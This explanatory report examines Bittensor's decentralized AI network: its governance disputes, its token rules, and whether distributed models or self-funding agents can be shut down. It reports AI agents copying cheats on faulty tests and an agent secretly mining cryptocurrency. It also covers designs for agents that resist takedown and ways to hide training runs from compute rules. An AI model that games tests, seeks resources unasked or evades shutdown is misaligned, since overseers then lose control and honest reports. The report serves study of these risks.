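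Warnings worked if they came before the cheat was marked as accepted. When an honest agent used the team's chat to point out the faulty test and the rule, 20% of agents copied a cheat that had no label. When the record already marked the cheat as accepted, 82% copied it despite the same warning. A line stating that an audit had reversed the acceptance and penalized the cheat reduced copying from 96% to 68%.

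Vaid also built networks of 256 agents, each able to see the work of six neighbours, and planted one cheating agent in each network. Within three rounds of the first cheating, the share of agents that cheated grew from 11% to 30%. Agents with a cheating neighbour cheated 44% of the time, compared with 2% for the rest. When planted honest agents posted warnings, the share of agents that cheated was 12% after three rounds.

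The cheating did not last long. In the same conversation, 70% of agents who had seen an accepted cheat went on to cheat on a second problem, compared with 32% of those who had not. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rates were 39% and 32%. In the large networks, all 3,055 agents followed the rule on the second problem. Vaid did not update the models' parameters, so the experiments show agents picking up cheating from what they read, not from training.

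The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway* describes cheating that spread in a similar way, through a shared library of accepted mathematical proofs.

### When the miners are agents

A subnet that publishes its winners' code resembles Vaid's shared record, with a payment in place of the "accepted" label. If miners let agents study the leading entries, one successful exploit could spread through a subnet within a few rounds, and many of the agents' owners might never learn of it. The search for gaps would then be faster than the argument assumes, and it would be harder to hold anyone responsible.

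Vaid's experiments are only partly comparable to subnets. Vaid's agents were teammates, while miners compete, and a subnet that pays only the top miner gives an agent little reason to copy an exploit exactly. Every problem in the experiments had a faulty test that no honest code could pass. Agents may have less reason to cheat on most real tasks, where they can score well honestly. The experiments also involved no money and covered only programming.

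Payment could also make matters worse through selection, which Vaid did not test. Miners choose which models to run. If a subnet's score has a gap, a miner whose model reports the gap earns less than one whose model exploits it. Low earners lose their places to newcomers, so models that report the gap would tend to disappear from the subnet even though no model had changed. A company that found its agents cheating could switch to a model that doesn't cheat, but a permissionless subnet cannot control which models its miners use, so it has to repair the score.

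Vaid recommends that a system accept work only after it passes hidden tests, and that it let honest agents warn the others before it is accepted. ORO's race already follows the first recommendation. Many subnets would find the second difficult, because they pay every 72 minutes and rivals have little reason to warn one another. They would also struggle to reverse an acceptance, since Bittensor cannot take back tokens a miner has already earned.

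## Who controls a decentralized network

The Opentensor Foundation and Jacob Steeves intervened when subnets exploited Bittensor's payment rules, yet supporters promote Bittensor as a network that no single party controls. In April 2026 Covenant AI, the company behind the network's best-known model, left Bittensor because of this contradiction and accused Steeves of running the network himself.

### Machines, owners and rules

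"Decentralized" can mean that a system runs on many machines, that many people own those machines, or that many people can change the rules. A system can have any of these without the others. Google runs its search engine on machines all over the world but owns all of them. Drivers for a taxi app own their cars, but the company sets the fares and can remove a driver. A housing cooperative may have only one building, but its residents vote on how to run it.

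Running a system on many machines protects it against a fire or a power cut, and having many owners protects it against one owner withdrawing. Only shared control of the rules protects participants who have already invested from someone changing the terms.

The dispute was about who controls Bittensor's rules. The network does have many machines and many owners. At least 70 accounts contributed to Covenant-72B, for example, though one team directed the run.

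### Three keys

Bittensor's blockchain has an administrative power called sudo, after the command that gives a computer user full control of a machine. Whoever holds it can replace the chain's software, including the formula that divides emissions. According to Bittensor's *Governance*, sudo belongs to the Triumvirate, a multisig account whose three keys all belong to the Opentensor Foundation. The account can act only with signatures from two of the three keys.

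Bittensor describes the keyholders as trusted developers whom the foundation appointed early in the network's history. In its roadmap, Bittensor concedes that this is a "centralized model", useful for starting the network but unsuitable for the long term.

In an earlier design, a Senate provided another check by voting on changes the Triumvirate proposed. Bittensor explained at the time that an attacker would have to compromise a Triumvirate member and also control most of the Senate. The Senate consisted of the 12 validators with the most stake, according to *Bittensor's Most Powerful Builder Just Quit*. By mid-2026, Bittensor had removed the Senate's code, leaving no on-chain voting.

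Rao Foundation's *Runtime 431 (proposed)* shows that an upgrade now requires two approvals, one from an automated build system and one from the Triumvirate. Anyone can rebuild the software from the published code and compare it byte for byte with the installed version to confirm that the keyholders installed what they published, but outsiders have no say in the decision.

The people who run the blockchain's machines don't have to agree to the new rules either. The rules are stored on the chain, and *The V431 Upgrade* (Arbos, 2026) told operators they could keep up without installing a new program. An operator who objects can leave or try to persuade others to run a rival copy of the chain.

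Control of the code has also moved between organizations. On 2 April 2026 the Opentensor Foundation transferred nine code repositories, including Bittensor's main software tools, to a new entity called Latent 11. BlockEden.xyz's *Bittensor's Two-Front Governance Crisis* (2026) argued that the move was meant to look like decentralization but put the network's only client software under one new organization. By July the chain and its tools were in one repository under another name, the Rao Foundation. Anyone can copy and edit the code, but the network runs only the version the keyholders approve.

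Steeves had given up his formal title two months earlier. When he stepped down as the Opentensor Foundation's chief executive in February, he told the community that "not much will change" and that he would still be in the same calls, according to TAO Daily's *Const Follows the Satoshi Arc, Steps Down as CEO of OpenTensor Foundation*. ("Const" is the name Steeves uses online.)

### Covenant AI's exit

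Sam Dare, the founder of Covenant AI, once worked at the Opentensor Foundation. His company ran the subnets Templar, Basilica (for computing power) and Grail (for fine-tuning). Steeves had helped start the company. Macrocosmos co-founder Will Squires recalled that Steeves funded Templar, wrote its first payment scheme and hired its first staff, according to TAO Daily's *Subnet Owners Respond to the Covenant Exit*.

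The company finished training Covenant-72B on 10 March 2026, and TAO rose about 90% that month. By early April the two men had fallen out. Steeves had sold some of his tokens in Covenant's subnets and had intervened in one of its Discord channels.

On the evening of 9 April, Dare announced that Covenant AI was leaving. The Block's *'It is decentralization theatre'* (2026) quotes him as calling the promise that no single entity controls Bittensor "a lie". He wrote that Steeves had effective control over the Triumvirate and changed the network whenever he chose, "without process and without consensus". Dare also accused him of four specific acts against Covenant. Steeves answered each of them the next day, as The Block's *Bittensor co-founder denies suspending subnet emissions after Covenant AI exit* (2026) reports:

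| Dare's accusation | Steeves's answer |
|---|---|
| Steeves suspended emissions to Covenant's subnets | He had no power to do that. He sold some of their tokens because the subnets were not running and were burning almost all their miners' rewards |
| He took away Covenant's power to moderate its own channels | He briefly stopped Dare from deleting honest criticism, later restored the ability, and never removed Dare's moderator role |
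| He declared Covenant's infrastructure obsolete on his own authority | He was "not even sure" what this meant |
| He timed large, visible token sales to put pressure on Covenant | The sales came to less than 1% of what he had invested in Dare's teams, and he could not hide them |

Steeves did not answer the charge that he controlled the Triumvirate, or the broader one that Bittensor's governance was a facade.

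The two accounts of the emissions conflict less than they seem to. At the time, a subnet's emissions depended on the net flow of TAO into it, so anyone who sold the subnet's tokens reduced its emissions. Steeves was right that every holder could do this, but he was one of Templar's top holders, so his sales could reduce emissions more than most holders' sales could. The formula averaged flows over about 87 days, according to FalconX, so a small sale would normally have reduced emissions gradually instead of stopping them.

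Steeves also complained the following week that Covenant was still collecting its owner's share, so evidently nobody had cut the company off completely. A month later, though, he announced which kinds of subnet the network would stop paying. He may have been unable to stop emissions himself, as he said, but still have had great influence over the people who could build a way to do it.

### The sale and the fall in price

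Within hours of the announcement, Dare sold Covenant's subnet tokens for about 37,000 TAO, then worth roughly $10 million. TAO Daily's *The Bittensor Schism* describes two main transfers, of 34,700 and 2,506 TAO. Many in the community called the sale a rug pull, the crypto term for promoting a token, then selling one's holdings and abandoning it.

Fish, the owner of another subnet, claimed that Steeves had built the first versions of Templar and Grail, given Dare the key to Templar for free and once paid him a Christmas bonus of 2,000 TAO. Fish thought Dare had wildly overreacted to Steeves selling about 5% of his tokens. Steeves's figure of less than 1% is consistent with this, because it compared the sales with the money he had invested. Steeves also alleged that Dare was trying to raise capital on the strength of Templar's success.

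The sale is poor evidence about whether Dare's accusations were true, because a founder would want to sell whether he believed that one man could ruin his subnets at any time or only wanted the money. In either case, Covenant's backers lost money. FalconX reports that the three subnets' tokens fell in price by as much as 40% almost instantly.

Reports of how far TAO itself fell differ, partly because they cover different periods. The Block measured a 15% drop, from $338 to $285, within two hours of the announcement. The price recovered to $294, then slid to about $262 by the next morning. TAO Daily reports an 18% fall from roughly $337 to $262, but those prices work out at 22%. FalconX puts the fall at 24% "within hours". The Block's two-hour figure is the best measure of the immediate reaction, since it has a stated start and end and leaves less time for other news to affect the price.

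### What the blockchain can settle

Bittensor's public ledger records the size and time of every token sale, so it can show how much Steeves sold, whether his sales came just before arguments with Covenant, and whether Dare began selling before he published his statement. It can also show whether anyone used sudo to change Covenant's subnets. It doesn't record why anyone sold or what happened on Discord.

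The accusation about the Triumvirate is harder to check. On the day Dare left, a new website called Tao Papers published documents it attributed to whistleblowers. According to Unchained, the site claims that 38 of the network's 41 upgrades between 2023 and 2026 came from infrastructure Steeves controlled. The site also says that Steeves's side signed first and the other two keyholders signed within minutes, without public discussion.

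Anyone can check the accounts and times on the chain, but connecting an account to Steeves takes other evidence. Quick signatures might mean that the other keyholders approved whatever he sent them, or that they had already reviewed the code in private. Even with a private review, the public would have had no part in the decision.

Steeves's public response is better evidence of his influence. On the night Dare left, he wrote that Bittensor "will invent lock-based subnet ownership". A version of it took effect three months later.

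### Conviction

Steeves explained the idea, which he called Conviction, on a community call on 15 April. Almost everything about a subnet could change except its owner, so an owner could sell every token, leave and still collect 18% of the subnet's emissions, as Covenant was doing. Under Conviction, people would lock up a subnet's tokens in support of a candidate, and ownership would go to the candidate with the most support.

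According to TAO Daily's *Bittensor Community Presses Const on the Conviction Upgrade. Here Are His Answers*, support would equal stake multiplied by time. Locked tokens would become free at a steady rate, and a lock's voting power would peak halfway through. A simple formula with these properties is

conviction = *S* × *t* × (1 − *t*/*T*)

where *S* is the number of tokens locked, *T* is the length of the lock and *t* is the time since it began. The part in brackets is the proportion still locked. Someone who locks 1,000 tokens for 12 months has a score of 2,250 after three months, 3,000 after six and 2,250 again after nine. A rival who locks 10,000 tokens the day before the count has a score of only about 330. This delay was meant to stop a rich buyer from seizing a subnet overnight.

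Community members worried about slower takeovers. macrozack's *From crisis to conviction* reports that one of them, Mog, warned at the end of the call that disgruntled miners could depose a subnet's owner. Miners are well placed to do so because they earn the tokens that confer voting power, and by default they earn more than twice as many as the owner does.

Miners may also be angry for bad reasons. When ORO stopped paying for shopping tasks whose answers miners had stored, the miners gaming those tasks lost income. Under Conviction, such miners could try to install an owner who would bring the old tasks back.

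Steeves thought a hostile takeover of a mature subnet would be nearly impossible. The attackers couldn't sell their locked tokens, while everyone else could sell theirs and leave the attackers with a worthless subnet. Validators could also refuse to follow the new owner, and loyal holders could lock their own tokens to support the previous owner.

These are good defences against attackers who want to own a valuable subnet, but weaker ones against attackers who can profit from its collapse. Steeves's own plans for 2026 included a way to bet against subnet tokens. The defences also depend on holders staying attentive, which is least likely on a small subnet. One owner told TAO Daily that taking over a low-value subnet might be cheaper than buying a new place on the network.

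### What Bittensor adopted

Bittensor introduced token locking in May 2026, but locks did not yet determine who owned a subnet. Early on, subnet owners accounted for 3.24 million of the 3.63 million locked tokens, according to a count cited in TAO Daily's *Conviction Finally Started Shipping*.

The July upgrade made ownership contestable on subnets more than a year old. It also replaced the proposed scoring formula. Someone can now choose a permanent lock, whose conviction rises quickly at first and then more slowly toward the number of tokens locked:

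conviction = *S* × (1 − e^(−*t*/43))

Here *t* is in days. The score reaches 63% of the locked tokens after 43 days and 86% after 86 days. By default, a lock gradually releases its tokens, so its conviction rises to a peak and then declines, as in the original proposal. Locks in support of the current owner count in full immediately.

The July rule transferred a subnet to the leading candidate if everyone's combined conviction exceeded 10% of the subnet's tokens, so even an owner who locked tokens in self-defence helped push conviction over the threshold. An accounting change in August accidentally made takeovers cheaper by leaving some tokens out of the subnet's total.

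Bittensor corrected both problems with a stricter rule, which took effect on 14 August according to Taostats' *Runtime 447 (release v447)*. A candidate must now lead and must also have conviction worth more than 18% of the eligible tokens. Bittensor's *Conviction Normalization* (2026) estimated what it would cost to buy enough tokens to take over each of the 88 subnets that were old enough:

| Rule | Median cost | Subnets costing under 1,000 TAO | Subnets whose pool could not supply enough tokens |
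|---|---|---|---|
| July: everyone's conviction above 10% | 2,182 TAO | 13 | 2 |
| Early August: the same, with fewer tokens in the total | 1,765 TAO | 23 | 1 |
| From 14 August: one candidate above 18% | 3,915 TAO | 5 | 21 |

A challenger who permanently locks 20% of the eligible tokens needs about 99 days for their score to pass 18%, and everyone can watch it rise. The owner can stop the attempt at any point by locking more tokens. When Bittensor did its calculations, the current owner was ahead on all 88 subnets.

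Conviction therefore mainly threatens owners who have sold their tokens or stopped paying attention. It would not have prevented Covenant's sale, since owners don't have to lock anything. But an owner who sold as Covenant did would have no defence against a successor, who could eventually take over the subnet and its 18% share.

The rule also favors people who already hold many tokens, and on Templar they included Steeves. He said on the April call that he would lock all his Templar tokens and hand the subnet to a team drawn from its miners. According to macrozack, he had already relaunched the subnet within about a week of Dare's departure. Whatever his intentions, the rule he proposed after Templar's founder left could help him choose the founder's replacement.

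### The plan to replace the Triumvirate

Conviction determines who runs a subnet, but not who writes the rules for the whole network. Before Dare left, Bittensor had begun to redesign how those rules are made, though TAO Daily's *Church of Rao Calls for Broader Community Input* noted that few community members had taken part.

Bittensor's *Governance Plan* (2026) sets out the new process:

1. One of up to 20 approved proposers submits a change.
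2. The Triumvirate has seven days to consider it, and two of its three members must agree.
3. Up to 32 reviewers then have between one and two days to object. Half the seats go to leading subnet owners and half to the validators with the most stake.
4. The change takes effect unless at least 51% of the reviewers vote against it. If at least 75% vote in favour, it takes effect immediately.

With all 32 seats filled by different people, 17 reviewers would have to vote no within a day or two to block a change. If 16 objected and the others didn't vote, the change would go ahead. The reviewers could stop an outrageous proposal that everyone noticed, but they would be less effective against a complicated one that took a week to understand.

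The reviewers couldn't pass anything the Triumvirate opposed. Miners and ordinary token holders would have no seats of their own. Since a few wallets hold most of the stake on most subnets, reserving half the seats for the largest holders could give more influence to people who are already powerful.

In May, Steeves promised that the new system would arrive "this summer" and that the Opentensor Foundation would then dissolve. TAO Daily's *Const Unveils Bittensor’s Most Aggressive Governance Roadmap Yet* reports that the first version of the code was already complete. The system would let proposers hold votes on cutting off emissions to abusive subnets. Steeves was still announcing those decisions himself that month.

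The handover did not happen that summer. In August, Bittensor's documentation still described the system as undeployed and warned that it would add no check on the Triumvirate until the reviewers were seated. FalconX had described Bittensor as pushing for fully decentralized governance by the end of the year, but none of the upgrades listed in Bittensor's *Releases* through October 2026 replaced the Triumvirate. Late in the year, subnet owners faced a new way to lose their positions that did not apply to the three keyholders.

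### Ocean Protocol and Fetch.ai

The Artificial Superintelligence Alliance of Fetch.ai, SingularityNET and Ocean Protocol had a more conventional structure, but its members also fell out. Under the 2024 merger, holders of SingularityNET's and Ocean's tokens could exchange them for Fetch.ai's token, FET, at fixed rates. The exchange was optional and the old tokens stayed valid, according to The Block's *Ocean Protocol withdraws from AI token alliance with Fetch.ai and SingularityNET*. The alliance also had a company, and Ocean appointed some of its directors.

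On 9 October 2025 the Ocean Protocol Foundation withdrew its directors from the Superintelligence Alliance and resigned from the company. It wanted to run its token independently and invited exchanges to consider relisting it. According to Forkast, Ocean said Fetch.ai had pressured it to convert tokens. The alliance's board responded that it was seeking legal advice about the consequences of Ocean's conduct. Fetch.ai's chief executive, Humayun Sheikh, complained the next day that Ocean had left "without any prior warning or discussion".

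Bubblemaps, a company that traces blockchain payments, found that Ocean Protocol appeared to have converted 661 million of its own tokens into about 286 million FET, worth $191 million. Unchained reports that by 14 October, nearly 270 million FET, worth about $120 million, had gone to the exchange Binance or to a firm that arranges large private trades. Sheikh accused Ocean of making unauthorized transfers and offered a $250,000 bounty for information.

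Ocean's main defence was that the tokens belonged to someone else. In statements that Bubblemaps collected, the foundation argued that oceanDAO, a separate body now called Ocean Expeditions, had never been a party to the merger agreement, and that the community's tokens were not the alliance's property. On 20 October, Fetch.ai published a notice to FET holders it considered affected.

As with Covenant, the blockchain records how many tokens moved and when. Owners usually send tokens to an exchange to sell them, though the transfer alone doesn't prove a sale. Establishing whether the merger agreement restricted what oceanDAO could do is harder, and requires the contract itself and perhaps a court ruling. Even if Ocean broke no agreement, people who had bought FET because they believed in the alliance could still lose money when such a large holder sold.

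### Money, control and safety

The Ocean dispute was mostly about money, particularly who had the right to sell a shared project's tokens. The Covenant dispute was about both control and money, because Dare believed Steeves could reduce his company's income whenever they disagreed. Neither dispute was about how an AI model behaved. Covenant had just released a chatbot without publishing any safety tests, but neither Dare nor Steeves raised this in their dispute.

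Central control has helped Bittensor deal with financial emergencies. Besides stopping subnet 28, the network's core developers halted the whole chain after a theft in 2024, according to The Block's *Bittensor identifies vulnerability behind $8 million exploit in post-mortem*. In August 2026, the Triumvirate could approve upgrades quickly, so Bittensor could fix the takeover rule in the same month it accidentally weakened it. A vote of thousands of token holders would probably have taken longer.

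The same power could protect people from a harmful model. If a subnet began selling an AI that wrote malware, the keyholders could change the rules to stop paying it, even if its token was popular and validators were making money from it. But they could also stop paying Aurelius after it reported dangerous behavior in a friend's model. The public record contains no example of either. Bittensor's planned governance rules specify who may vote and how long they have, but set no standard for when the network should act against a dangerous model.

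## Whether a decentralized network can be stopped

Bittensor's keyholders could stop paying for a dangerous model, but the model would still be on the miners' machines. To shut it down, someone would have to get the owners of those machines to turn them off. Long's No-Off Problem is the difficulty of doing this when many independent people run a model and profit from it.

### Why a model might stay on

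A company can shut down its own model by cutting the power to its servers, and a handful of people can give the order. Long thinks a network would be much harder to shut down, for these reasons:

1. The model keeps working as long as enough machines stay online to hold all of it.
2. The machines' owners earn money from the model, so leaving costs them income.
3. The same income attracts newcomers, who replace the owners who leave.

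A very persuasive model could also get machines for itself by winning people over. Long points out that it wouldn't need self-awareness to do this, since its trainers could have designed it to be persuasive.

He concludes that all the participants would have to withdraw their machines within a short time. That is too strong for the design he proposes, in which no machine holds the whole model. Suppose a network splits a model into 40 pieces and stores each piece on 10 machines. The model fails if all 10 copies of any piece disappear. If each owner leaves with probability *q*, independently of the others, the chance that the model survives is

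(1 − *q*¹⁰)⁴⁰

The model has a 96% chance of surviving if each owner has a 50% chance of leaving, but only about a 1% chance if each owner has an 80% chance of leaving. Shutting it down would therefore require a large majority of owners, but not all, to leave before the network could copy the missing pieces to new machines.

A network like Templar is harder to shut down in this respect because every miner has a full copy of the model. Covenant AI also published Covenant-72B's weights, so people could keep running the model if the network disappeared. Kryś and colleagues argue that governments still have some control over openly released models, because serving one to many users takes specialized chips that are mostly in large data centres. A network that spread this work over thousands of small machines would weaken that control.

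Long's second and third reasons depend on the payments continuing. If exchanges stopped trading a network's token, or its price collapsed, owners would have much less reason to stay on the network. A government that couldn't reach the machines might still be able to reduce what their owners earn.

### Sabotage as an emergency brake

Long says outsiders could halt a training run by joining the network and submitting bad updates until the model stopped improving. They would lose money, but a government that feared a catastrophe might gladly accept the loss.

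Whether sabotage would work depends on how the network checks contributions. Suppose each update needs a stake of 38 tokens and the network rechecks 5% of updates. A saboteur who submits 1,000 bad updates loses about 50 stakes, or 1,900 tokens, and gets about 950 bad updates into the model. If checks took little enough compute to run on every update, the saboteur would lose 38,000 tokens and get no bad updates in. Long says the only remaining option might then be physical, such as disrupting communication infrastructure.

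Checks strong enough to keep out vandals and competitors therefore also keep out people who are trying to stop a dangerous run. Even imperfect checks can prevent sabotage from stopping a run, since a scoring system like Gauntlet soon drops miners whose updates make the model worse.

This way of stopping a network also works only during training, because a finished model has no more updates to corrupt. Saboteurs who hosted pieces of the model could still return false results to users.

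Designers could avoid the dilemma by adding an off switch, such as a committee that can halt the network. But then the committee would control the network, which many supporters of decentralization want to avoid. Bittensor has kept central control of this kind, and the Opentensor Foundation used it in July 2024.

### The July 2024 theft

In May 2024 a thief used leaked credentials to upload a fake version of Bittensor's software to PyPI, a public library of Python programs. The fake version sent users' private keys to a web address that closely resembled the foundation's. On 2 July the thief began using the keys to empty wallets. The Block put the loss at about 32,000 TAO, then worth $8 million.

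Manifold's *Bittensor PyPi Hack* (2024) describes how Manifold, a company that works on Bittensor, responded by helping to close a bridge, a service for moving the value of tokens between blockchains. The foundation then separately restricted Bittensor's own chain.

| Time on 2 July (UTC) | Event | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 7:06 pm | The thief starts emptying wallets | The Block |
| 7:20 pm | The thief starts moving TAO to Ethereum over the bridge | Manifold |
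| 7:26 pm | The foundation notices unusual transfers | The Block |
| 7:27 pm | Outsiders warn Manifold | Manifold |
| 7:31 pm | Manifold and the bridge's team close the bridge | Manifold |
| 7:41 pm | The foundation puts the chain in "safe mode" | The Block |

The thief had already moved 3,000 TAO over the bridge and, not knowing it had closed, sent another 10,000, which the bridge's operators trapped. Manifold credited its speed mostly to being in the right place at the right time.

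Fifteen minutes after it noticed the theft, the foundation put the chain's validators, the machines that process its transactions, behind a firewall so that no other machine could connect. About a day and a half later, users still couldn't make transactions.

This is strong evidence that one organization could halt Bittensor's ledger in 2024 without a vote. It is much weaker evidence that anyone could stop an AI model running on the network, because the foundation could block transactions but had no way to turn off the miners' machines. Almost everyone on the network also wanted the thief stopped. If the foundation had tried to halt a profitable model, the miners would have had a reason to resist, and they could have sold answers directly to customers or started a rival copy of the chain.

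### Agents that pay for their own computing

Some developers have tried to create AI agents that nobody can take over. They put the agent's passwords and crypto wallet in secure hardware, which is meant to keep out even the machine's owner. Nous Research's *setting your pet rock free* describes an agent with a Twitter account whose password came from inside this hardware. The account had no phone number and its email address had no recovery option, so the developer couldn't reset the password and take back the account.

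Spore.fun, which Marvin Tong and the Phala Network team launched in December 2024, added reproduction. Hu and Rong (2025) followed it for four months and interviewed two of its developers for *Spore in the Wild*. Each agent issues a meme coin, a token whose value depends mostly on online attention, and promotes it on X. The agent uses its funds to rent secure hardware from Phala. If the coin's total value reaches $500,000, the agent creates offspring with slightly different settings. If the coin doesn't reach that value within a set time, for example 14 days, the agent's program shuts the agent down.

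One of the project's rules was that "AI must be created only by AI", but the developers still intervened. Traders called snipers, many of them automated, bought the initial supply of new coins as soon as it appeared. According to Hu and Rong, this wiped out the first generation of agents. The developers hurriedly changed how agents launched their coins, then had to change it again because the new method annoyed legitimate buyers. Secure hardware may have protected each agent from interference, but people could still decide how later agents would work.

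Thirteen offspring agents were created over four generations. By 18 May 2025, only the original agent was still running, with about $114,000 in its wallet. The others had shut down because of the project's own rules and a hostile market, without a regulator's involvement.

Secure hardware also doesn't prevent a host from switching off a machine. Phala could disconnect the servers the agents run on, although it advertises that they evolve "without human intervention". X could suspend the accounts the agents use to attract buyers.

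Qu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Sovereign Agent*, call this kind of dependence a choke point. An agent may earn more than it spends, but if it runs on one host, that host can stop it no matter how much money it has. To get around this, an agent would have to copy itself to new hosts faster than people could remove the copies:

λ(spawn) > λ(takedown)

Suppose an agent has 100 copies, and each makes a new copy every ten days on average. If hosts and governments remove 8% of the copies a day, there will be about 180 after a month. If they remove 12% a day, there will be about 55. To stop the agent, they would have to keep removing copies faster than new ones are made, but they wouldn't have to find every copy at once.

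Qu and colleagues argue that the necessary parts already exist, including cloud services that accept cryptocurrency. But in April 2026 they found little evidence that agents could support themselves for long. One agent had published more than 2,000 blog posts and earned about $200 in a week. On a benchmark of freelance projects, a leading agent succeeded only 2.5% of the time. Agents have improved quickly since those tests, so they may soon earn enough to support themselves.

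Developers' desire to profit could make early agents easier to stop. Qu and colleagues expect many developers to share a wallet with their agents to collect some of the earnings. If all copies of an agent depend on that wallet, the developer can stop them by emptying it.

### Harm that continues after the agent stops

A bank can freeze an account and often reverse a payment, but on most blockchains nobody can do either. In *Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency and Smart Contracts Creates New Vectors*, Marino and Juels (2025) argue that this makes harm by AI agents harder to stop and undo.

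They imagine an operator who tells an agent to increase its cryptocurrency holdings however it sees fit. The agent writes a smart contract that runs a pyramid scheme. Investigators may struggle to work out which agent did it, or even whether it was an agent. If they find the agent and shut it down, the contract can keep taking money from new victims, because usually nobody can delete it. A contract could also offer a bounty for a crime and pay it automatically long after the agent was gone.

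The real incidents that Marino and Juels describe are smaller. An agent called Lobstar Wilde meant to tip someone $100 but sent tokens worth $450,000. An attacker tricked another agent, AIxbt, into sending $100,000 of cryptocurrency. Alibaba researchers found that an agent they were developing had opened hidden network connections to mine cryptocurrency without being asked. This case is the most relevant to the No-Off Problem because the agent sought resources on its own.

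Agents that need ordinary money, or goods from sellers who don't accept cryptocurrency, still have to use exchanges. Governments can require exchanges to identify customers and block suspicious ones. Some issuers of stablecoins, tokens designed to hold a steady value, can also freeze funds. An agent might get around these controls by choosing a lax exchange or using a mixer, a service that hides where tokens came from.

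Marino and Juels propose spending limits, wallets that need a person's signature, and contracts with kill switches. These are sensible for developers who want to keep control of their agents, but those who want an unstoppable agent can leave them out. Marino and Juels also acknowledge that blockchains are easier to interrupt than their reputation suggests, and mention that Ethereum has reversed transactions at least once. An agent that kept its money on Bittensor could not have spent it during the July 2024 halt.

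### How large the training runs are

A model that nobody can stop is more worrying if it is very capable. Laws often use the number of arithmetic operations in training as a rough measure of capability. Covenant-72B took about 4.8 × 10²³ operations, according to Rahman's *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026), which is well below the thresholds in current law:

| Rule | Threshold | What happens above it | Covenant-72B |
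|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ | Safety evaluations and red-teaming | About 21 times below |
| California's SB 53 | 10²⁶ | Transparency and incident reports | About 210 times below |
| Treaty proposed by Scher and colleagues in 2025 | 10²⁴ | A ban on training | About half the limit |

Epoch AI estimated in December 2025 that the compute used in the largest training runs conducted over the internet was growing 20-fold a year, compared with fivefold for the leading companies' runs. If both rates continued, the internet runs would catch up in about five and a half years. At 20-fold a year, a successor to Covenant-72B would pass the EU's compute threshold in about a year and California's in less than two.

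Growth has not been that steady, however. Covenant-72B, finished in March 2026, used no more training compute than the top of the range Epoch AI had already given for earlier runs, about 6 × 10²³ FLOP. The 20-fold rate also covers years when the runs were tiny, and so easy to scale up.

Epoch AI thought the techniques for large training runs over the internet probably existed and that finding enough chips would be harder. A network with Folding@home's peak computing power could do about 2 × 10²⁵ operations in 100 days, enough to pass the EU's threshold. One with as much invested in hardware as Bitcoin, about $30 billion, could reach 3 × 10²⁷. Epoch AI concluded that networks could grow 30 to 3,000 times larger but were unlikely to catch up with the leading companies this decade.

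Fixed thresholds also become less effective over time, because better algorithms let developers train equally capable models with less computing. Rahman uses an estimate that algorithms for the main stage of training become three times as efficient each year. At that rate, a developer could match a model trained with 10²⁶ operations two years later with about a ninth as many, far below California's threshold. A decentralized network would benefit too, but only if it could get the new methods.

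### One owner or many

Policy debates often confuse two ways of spreading out a training run. Kryś and colleagues call training "distributed" when it runs in several places under one coordinator, as when OpenAI trained GPT-4.5 in more than one data centre. They call it "decentralised" when a community supplies the machines and nobody coordinates the whole process.

The No-Off Problem is about fully decentralised runs, which nobody has the power to stop, though they may be easy to find because they have to attract contributors. A distributed run may be hard to find, but it has an owner who can stop it.

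Kryś and colleagues noted in 2025 that no project had become fully decentralized. Some depend on a single server to combine the updates, and others depend on an organization that assigns the work. Covenant-72B's miners were anonymous, but Covenant AI directed the training run, and the validator with the most stake chose which updates counted. Either Covenant AI or that validator could probably have stopped the run, at least until someone else took over its role.

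### What it costs to hide a training run

People worried about hidden training runs before decentralized networks could do much training. In late 2024, Hyperdimensional's *Decentralized Training and the Fall of Compute Thresholds* warned that if data centres had to identify only their largest customers, a developer could avoid the rule by splitting a training run among several data centres.

Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet* reports that Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz, who study the regulation of computing, thought the fears were overstated. They argued that only about a dozen companies owned enough computing power to train leading models, even if the training were spread across many sites, and that governments could watch those companies' chip purchases. Transformer added that a shift toward reinforcement learning, which requires less communication between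 chips, could make this monitoring harder.

Rahman, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, calculated what hiding a training run would cost. Rahman imagines a rich developer facing the treaty proposed by Scher and colleagues, which would require owners to register any cluster more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100 chips. The developer buys many clusters just small enough to avoid registration, puts them in different places, and links them at 100 megabits per second, slower than the average American home connection.

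Training this way wastes some of the computing. Rahman estimates how many operations in a single data centre would do the same job:

*C*(local) = *C*(raw) × η

The efficiency, η, is the product of up to four factors:

- Infrequent sharing: a model with 250 billion parameters whose copies train for 50 steps between updates keeps about 91% of its efficiency.
- Compression: shrinking updates 150-fold, roughly as Covenant-72B did, costs about 1%.
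- Diverging copies: averaging many copies that have learned different things leaves between 15% and 90%, usually the largest loss.
- Splitting: if one copy has to span several sites, compressing the data that passes between them costs more.

Another penalty, χ, applies because small sites can't hold a large model. The developer has to train a small model for longer than is efficient, which improves it less than the same computing would improve a larger one. Multiplying *C*(local) by χ gives the amount of efficiently used computing that would produce an equally good model.

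| Threshold passed | Hardware | Cost | Equivalent well-used computing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ (proposed treaty) | 32 H100s at 2 sites | $1.6 million | 1.3 × 10²⁴ |
| 10²⁵ (EU) | 544 GH200s at 34 sites | $31 million | 6.4 × 10²⁴ |
| 10²⁶ (California) | 75,296 H100s at 4,706 sites | $3.8 billion | 2.1 × 10²⁵ |

The machines would need about 2.7 × 10²⁵ operations to match what a single data centre could do with 10²⁵, the EU's threshold. At California's threshold, the developer would spend $3.8 billion on hardware for a model that a normal data centre could have matched with about a fifth of the threshold's operations.

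The two lower prices are more reliable than the highest one. Rahman based the efficiency factors on experiments with no more than 16 billion parameters and 16 copies, but the largest run in the table has more than 2,000 copies. All the estimates allow the developer about two years, which gives investigators time to find the sites. However, Covenant-72B compressed its updates far more than Rahman originally assumed possible, so the simulator may underestimate future methods.

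We can't infer an open network's costs from these prices. Rahman's developer owns all the machines and can trust them, while a network has to pay strangers and check their work. But the network doesn't have to buy the hardware, because its miners supply it. It also doesn't usually try to hide, because it needs to advertise for miners. Rahman's results show that a rich company could secretly break a rule based on cluster size, but they are only indirect evidence about whether governments could stop a public network.

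### Countermeasures

Rahman rated measures for catching the hidden developer but did not assess them against a public network. The last column below shows how they might work against one.

| Measure | Rahman's rating against a private developer | Likely effect on a public network |
|---|---|---|
| Registering chips and verifying their location | High | Could identify miners, if their countries took part |
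| Rewarding whistleblowers | High | Small, because the run is no secret |
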